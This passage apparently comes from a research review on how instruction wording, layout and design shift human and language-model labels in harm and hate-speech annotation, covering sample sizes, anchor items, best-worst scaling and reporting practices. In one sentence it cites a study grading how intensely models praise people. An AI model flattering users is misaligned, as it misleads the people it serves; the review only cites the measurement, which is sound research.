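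The check may even lead developers to reject the judge they wanted. Suppose a judge ranks 1,000 responses by severity exactly as people do, and flags the 100 that annotators would call harmful under neutral instructions. If more alarming instructions lower the annotators' threshold by 0.3, they will call 160 responses harmful, and the judge's kappa with them will be only 0.74. The developers might then lower the judge's cutoff to fix what looks like a fault. Among 100,000 similar responses, the judge would then flag 16,000 instead of 10,000.

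Human labels can determine the cutoff applied to an AI judge's scores. The judge that scored responses from 1 to 5 had a kappa of 0.65 with Wan and colleagues' human annotator at a cutoff of 3, and 0.31 at a cutoff of 5. A developer would therefore choose 3, but an annotator who counted only severe harm might have agreed more closely with the judge at a cutoff of 5.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) used more raters to check its AI judge. Four computer science students scored responses to 120 prompts for severity of harm, from 0 to 3. On average, the judge's scores were about as close to the students' as one student's scores were to the average of the other three. This is good evidence that the judge can replace another student who uses the same guidelines. The check can't show whether the guidelines made all four students too strict or too lenient, or, because all the responses came from one model,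 whether the judge is equally accurate for others.

Changing the labels can also change a safety classifier. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) replaced the original labels on a set of prompts with new human ratings on a four-point harm scale. With the prompts and training procedure unchanged, the classifier's average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts it catches with how often its warnings are right, rose from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding people's descriptions of what the user intended raised it to 0.822. The new labels differed from the old ones in more than the wording of the question, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of framing. To isolate it, researchers would have to vary only the instructions, as Kern and colleagues varied only the layout.

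## Measuring and reducing the effects

An experiment that varies only the instructions is easy to design, and most projects could build one into annotation they are already paying for. Recruiting enough people is the difficult part.

### The basic test

Suppose researchers want to know whether the sentence "Remember that harmful content can hurt real people" in their instructions changes the labels they collect. They write two versions of the instructions that differ only in whether they include that sentence. Both should be versions that a careful researcher might have chosen. An absurd instruction would probably change the labels too, but that result wouldn't reveal much about real datasets.

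The project assigns annotators to a version at random after they have accepted the work, so the wording can't affect who signs up. Kern and colleagues did this with their five layouts. Each person sees only one version, and both groups label the same posts, shuffled separately for each person.

The project can then compare the share of harmful labels in the two groups and convert the difference into a threshold shift. It should also count the posts whose merged label differs between the groups, since changes in opposite directions can leave the share the same. Two groups with identical instructions would also disagree about some posts, so the count needs a baseline from a third group that uses the first version of the instructions.

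Several of the studies described earlier treated every label as independent evidence, which overstates what they found. One annotator can have a large effect on the results. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7% of items as stigmatizing, while two experienced annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. If the new annotator had also received new instructions, researchers might have attributed a difference of more than 36 points to the new wording. The simplest safeguard is to calculate the share of harmful labels for each person and compare the averages of those shares, so that each person counts once.

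### How many people it takes

Suppose the project wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%, a threshold shift of 0.14, at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number of independent labels in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.35, n is about 1,370. That would be enough if 1,370 people each labeled one post. When each person labels *m* posts, the number of labels has to be multiplied by the design effect:

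design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the within-person correlation, roughly the share of variation in labels that comes from some people being stricter than others. If ρ is 0.1 and each person labels 50 posts, the design effect is 5.9.

| Posts per person | Design effect | Labels per version | People per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,370 | 1,370 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2,600 | 260 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 8,100 | 160 |
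| 200 | 20.9 | 28,700 | 140 |

Increasing the number of posts per person from 50 to 200 requires more than three times as many labels and saves only about 20 people. The project needs at least about 137 people per version, however many posts each person labels. Detecting a rise of 2.5 points instead of 5 takes roughly four times as many people, or about 640 per version at 50 posts each.

These figures are somewhat high, because both groups label the same posts and differences between posts partly cancel out. The correlation may also be lower. If it is 0.03, as in the 2022 experiment on question order, about 70 people per version would be enough. Kern and colleagues had roughly 180 people per layout, which is enough even if the correlation is 0.1. Li, Papay and Klinger had about 75 people per instruction, with 20 texts each, and would have needed about 200 to detect a five-point rise reliably.

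### Repeated, reworded and shared items

A project that can't afford a full experiment can still learn something by planting special items in the queue.

Showing an annotator the same item twice measures how consistent they are. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had people rate how positive or negative words and phrases were on a nine-point scale, then rate 180 of them again a few minutes to a few days later. People changed their ratings 37% of the time, and more often after longer gaps. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends this check for hate speech because a person can be consistent even when others disagree with them. Its researchers knew of no earlier hate speech project that had used the check.

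A changed answer can reflect learning rather than error. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeled techniques of social influence before and after a long annotation project. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.44 (Krippendorff's alpha), compared with about 0.32 between different people. According to the paper, perfect agreement with their earlier labels would mean they had learned nothing in between.

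Rewording an item or question can reveal an effect of the instrument, but only if the resulting changes in scores are compared with those that occur when people answer the same version twice. Repeats alone can't reveal the effect because the instrument doesn't change. If 17% of people's scores change substantially after a rewording and 12% do when the wording stays the same, only about 5 percentage points can be attributed to the rewording.

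Anchor items are a fixed set that every group or batch of annotators labels. They help separate changes in the content from changes in the annotation process when both may have occurred. Suppose the share of posts labeled harmful rises from 30% in January to 38% in June, while the share among 500 anchor posts labeled in both months rises from 30% to 35%. In a probit model, the annotators' threshold has fallen by 0.14 standard deviations. With January's threshold, about 33% of the June posts would have been labeled harmful, so changes in the posts account for only about 3 of the 8 percentage points. The anchors don't show whether new instructions, new staff or a different mix of surrounding posts lowered the threshold, and they can't detect an effect that was already present in January.

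Anchors can also put individual raters on a common scale. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has 70 reference comments that more than 200 people each rated. Its developers used a Rasch model, described in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), which estimates the chance that a rater chooses one answer over the next milder one:

log odds = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − rater's threshold − difficulty of that step on the scale

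If the right-hand side is 1 for an average rater, that rater has a 73% chance of choosing the harsher of the two answers. For a rater whose threshold is one unit higher, the chance is 50%. Once the model has estimated each rater's threshold, it can adjust for cases where one comment happened to go to strict raters and another to lenient ones. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) concedes that designing and validating such a questionnaire takes substantial work.

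### Where the variation comes from

Chew and colleagues use a related statistical model to estimate how much of the variation in labels comes from items, annotators and situations. They tested it on a task unrelated to harm, in which four annotators read 500 sentence pairs, decided whether one sentence followed from the other, and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each answer and explanation made sense, without knowing whose it was.

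This let the researchers define a mistake in two ways. When they counted any departure from the group's consensus as a mistake, differences between items made up about 80% of the variance that the model could attribute to a source. When they instead counted answers that the same person later rejected, nearly all of that variance came from differences between annotators. Clearer items therefore seem more likely to reduce mistakes under the first definition, and closer attention to individual annotators under the second.

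A further analysis looked at which annotators accepted each other's reasoning. Some were consistently harder to convince than others, and some pairs accepted each other's answers more often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues take this as evidence that the annotators had different but coherent interpretations, though they acknowledge that two annotators might agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples.

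Four annotators are very few for estimating how much people vary. The estimate of situational error is even weaker, because the "trials" in the consensus analysis were two ways of scoring the same answer, not two separate attempts at the task, so it barely measures the effects of tiredness or distraction.

The test also did not cover the effect of the instructions, because everyone had the same ones. A researcher who had randomly assigned people to different versions of the instructions could add two terms to the model. One would measure how far a version shifts all the labels, and the other whether it shifts some items more than others, as a cue about one topic would.

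### Do model annotators remove the problem?

Language models don't get tired or skip questions to finish early, and they can label the same item many times. Reiter and colleagues tested whether the models' labels still depend on how researchers set up the task. They had seven models label Kern and colleagues' 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using the same definitions throughout.

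The models labeled tweets under 12 designs. They judged the two labels in separate requests or in a single request with either label first. They saw one tweet or six at a time, and either did or didn't have to state their confidence. Each model went through each design three times, which produced about 756,000 labels of each kind.

When a model repeated the same design, its labels agreed at a median kappa of 0.91. Between designs, the median fell to 0.76, even though the researchers had first merged the three runs, which should have removed some random variation. Someone who checked a model only by repeating the same design would have overestimated how stable its labels were.

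The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the combinations of model and design, a threshold shift of 1.13. Much of that shift was due to the choice of model. Reiter and colleagues left out the designs that asked for confidence when comparing the effect of design alone with Kern and colleagues' human data, because none of the human layouts had asked for it.

| Label | Standard deviation across human layouts | Standard deviation across model designs |
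|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Hate speech | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

The models' labels varied more, but the comparison isn't quite fair because only the models were shown six tweets at once, and that layout had some of the largest effects. It lowered the share of offensive labels by 20 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by only 0.1 points for GPT-5.4. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and its labels also varied when it repeated the same design. Stronger models may be less sensitive to design, but seven models are too few to establish a trend, and newer models have since overtaken all of them.

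Sachdeva and Boudol found a similar pattern when they reversed the order of the ten questions in the Measuring Hate Speech questionnaire. Of the nine models they tested, the reversal significantly affected only the four that scored lowest on a general index of ability. All four became less likely to choose the more hateful answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up one step on a scale fell by nearly half.

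People and models can also react to the same kind of change in opposite ways. Asking about both labels together lowered people's use of the offensive label by 6.0 points but raised the models' use of it by 2.7 points. A plausible reason is that some people ticked only one box to save clicks, which doesn't apply to models. A project therefore can't test its instructions on people and assume that the results apply to its AI judge, or the reverse.

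Reiter and colleagues argue that a model's stated confidence can't replace a comparison of designs, partly because asking for it changes the labels. Asking raised the share of offensive labels by 2.3 points. In their detailed results, though, when one tweet's offensive-language label changed between designs and another's didn't, GPT-5.4 was less confident about the first in about 93% of pairs. Low confidence could therefore help a project choose which items to send to people, but it doesn't show how much a different design would change the overall share of offensive labels.

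Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two designs on the same items with every candidate model. Two are enough to show that labels depend on the design, but not to estimate the full range of results. The test is cheap. Labeling all 3,000 tweets three times with GPT-5.4 cost about $12 one tweet at a time, or $3 in batches of six.

### Clearer rules

Detailed guidelines raised agreement from 0.20 to 0.78 in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. Projects can often improve their guidelines by discussing disagreements. In *Hate Towards the Political Opponent* (2021), two annotators labeled tweets about the 2020 US election in rounds of 100. Agreement was poor in the first round, so they discussed their differences and the team expanded the guidelines. Kappa for hateful or offensive language was 0.42 in the second round and 0.73 in the third.

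The two annotators had also had more practice and had heard each other's reasoning. One of them later labeled another 100 tweets alongside a newcomer, which was a better test of the written rules. Their kappa was 0.62, which suggests that the rules accounted for much of the improvement but not all.

The revised guidelines also stressed that name-calling counts as hateful and offensive. That settles an open question but changes what the label means, so the team would need to relabel the earlier tweets before combining the rounds.

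A short definition may do little to make ratings more reliable. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* describes a survey in which one of two groups saw a definition of hate speech before rating messages about refugees. That group partly aligned their opinions with the definition, but their ratings were no more reliable. Breaking the judgment into smaller questions may work better. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) reports higher agreement in a pilot test when annotators answered several layers of questions and never had to decide whether a comment was "hate speech". The project team then has to decide which combinations of answers count as harmful, but it can change that rule later without collecting new annotations.

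### Comparing items instead of rating them

In best-worst scaling, annotators see several items, usually four, and pick the most and the least harmful. If A is the most harmful and D the least, those two answers settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only B against C. Each item appears in several sets, and its score is

score = share of times chosen as most harmful − share of times chosen as least harmful

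The score runs from −1 to 1. A cue that makes everything seem equally worse cancels out, as it does in preference data.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale on 3,207 words and phrases. They split the annotations in half at random, calculated scores from each half, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. With the same number of annotations, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling needed about 30% as many annotations to reach 0.95. Its advantage was largest for difficult phrases, such as positive ones containing "not" or "nothing", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

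Hada and colleagues used the method to score 6,000 Reddit comments for offensiveness, collecting 48 judgments per comment. Scores from two halves of the judgments had a Pearson correlation of 0.88. The study had no comparison group using a rating scale.

*Annotating Hate Speech* (Poletto, Basile and colleagues, 2019) compared yes-or-no labels, a five-point scale and best-worst scaling on about 4,000 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. Best-worst scaling took the most time and cost the most money, and the researchers still had to choose a cutoff on its scores to train a yes-or-no classifier. A cutoff of 0 classified 45% of tweets as hate speech and a cutoff of 0.75 classified 4%, according to the counts in the results table, which differ somewhat from the percentages in the text. That is a threshold shift of about 1.6, far larger than any effect of instructions or layout in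 this literature. Best-worst scaling moves the choice of threshold from the annotators to the researchers, which is an improvement if they report the choice, because others can then try a different one.

The scores are also relative. Annotators must choose a "most harmful" item even when all four in a set are harmless, so a score of 0.5 may describe much milder content in one dataset than in another. Anchor items that appear in both datasets can link the scales. The same problem arises when each person's scale is built from separate comparisons. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) notes that such comparisons don't establish where one person's judgments stand relative to another's.

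Evidence on whether comparing is faster than rating is mixed. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had lawyers assess legal work that AI had written at three intended levels of quality. Choosing the better of two documents took less than half as long as scoring them against a list of criteria. It also recovered the intended order better, with a correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.15 for scoring. The gap was smaller for single judgments, where comparisons put the better document ahead 67% of the time and scores 54%. However, a list of criteria shows why a document scored badly, which a choice between two documents doesn't. For the much simpler task of matching captions to images, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant saving in time.

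Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues warn in *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks* (2022) that best-worst scaling may be impractical for companies whose annotation systems expect one label per item. It is still used to evaluate models, for instance in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), which used 718 comparisons to grade how intensely models praise people. For harm judgments, it is probably best used on a smaller set of borderline items, where a precise ranking is worth the extra cost.

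### Shuffling and reminders

Shuffling items evens out the influence of the preceding item and takes almost no effort. Chew and colleagues recommend it along with shorter sessions and breaks. Shuffling doesn't reduce the influence of the overall mix of content, such as a queue full of abuse, because raters still see the same items.

Reminders about bias are equally easy to add, but there is less reason to expect them to work. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019) asked crowdworkers to label statements on controversial topics as neutral or opinionated. According to *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), their reminders asked workers to consider how their own opinions might affect their judgments. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) cites the experiment as evidence that both such reminders and asking workers to think about how others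 would answer can reduce bias.

Reminding annotators to set aside their opinions makes sense when they are judging whether a statement is neutral, because that question is about the statement. Descriptive harm annotation, however, is meant to collect their opinions. Asking annotators how others would respond changes the question from harm to oneself to harm to others, which raised ratings in Wang and colleagues' study of images. A warning about bias against a particular group makes it fairly clear to annotators which answers the researchers fear. Projects should test a reminder before adopting it, as they would any other change of wording.

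### Using several versions at once

A project can write several defensible versions of the labeling task, assign annotators to them at random and combine the labels. If the versions' effects are independent, the typical error in their average is divided by the square root of the number of versions. The share of hate speech labels varied across Kern and colleagues' layouts with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, so averaging five such layouts would reduce it to about 1.2 points. The project can also use the differences between versions to estimate the uncertainty in its labels, which it couldn't do with a single version.

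Using several versions of an annotation task takes extra setup and lowers agreement between annotators, which a client might mistake for poor quality. It also doesn't correct errors that all the versions share, such as using only examples of hate speech that contain slurs. Pooling the labels makes sense only when annotators answer the same question in every version.

### Publishing the instrument

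Publishing the instructions lets other people find problems in them, though it doesn't change any labels. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) includes the seven-point toxicity scale its human raters used. Raters were asked for their own judgment, but the highest point is for text that many people would likely find offensive or that constitutes hate speech, so a rater could reasonably wonder whose reaction counts. A "clear offensive or derogatory implication" already belongs at point 4, so the same sentence might fit either point 4 or the highest point, which nobody could have noticed from the scores alone.

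Reiter and colleagues want reports on model annotators to give the model and its version, the prompt, the task structure, how items were presented, whether the model was asked for its confidence, the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) and the date. A comparable report on human annotators would include the recruitment notice, definitions, examples, warnings, screenshots, the order and mix of items, any feedback, and the rule for merging answers. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* offers 12 points to consider before and after collecting labels.

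Publishing each annotator's answers matters as much as publishing the instructions. Hada and colleagues released both, so other researchers can combine the answers differently or look for unusual annotators. A project that used several versions of the instructions should also record which one each annotator saw. Companies may have reasons to keep their instructions secret, such as to avoid helping people evade a filter, but they could still publish how much their labels changed when they tested a second version.

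### Suppress the variation or keep it?

Most of these remedies try to make labels vary less, which some researchers consider the wrong goal for subjective tasks. Röttger and colleagues point out that descriptive labels carry information about the people who gave them. LGBTQ+ people and young adults, for example, are more likely to rate social media comments as toxic. A project that trains its annotators until they all agree loses that information, and a majority vote can hide it too.

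The case for suppressing variation in labels is strongest when a platform uses them to enforce its rules. Users can fairly expect the same rule to apply no matter who reviews their posts. If the rule is unfair to some group, the platform should change it openly instead of leaving the outcome to whichever annotators were working that day.

Chew and colleagues treat situational error as noise under either view, while differences between items and between people may be worth keeping. Variation between equivalent instruments is also noise. If annotators randomly assigned to different screen layouts call tweets hateful at different rates, the difference can't represent two communities' views, because chance decided who was in which group. A difference between Black and white annotators that persists across several layouts and on repeated items is much better evidence of a difference in perspective.

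Some variation comes from items that one person could reasonably label in more than one way. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) contrasts two forms of a toxicity question. One asks for the single best option out of "very toxic", "toxic" and "not toxic", and the other asks for every option that could reasonably apply. Someone torn about a sarcastic comment can choose both "toxic" and "not toxic" when allowed several options. If they have to choose one, a slight change in wording might change their answer, and the dataset wouldn't show that they were unsure.
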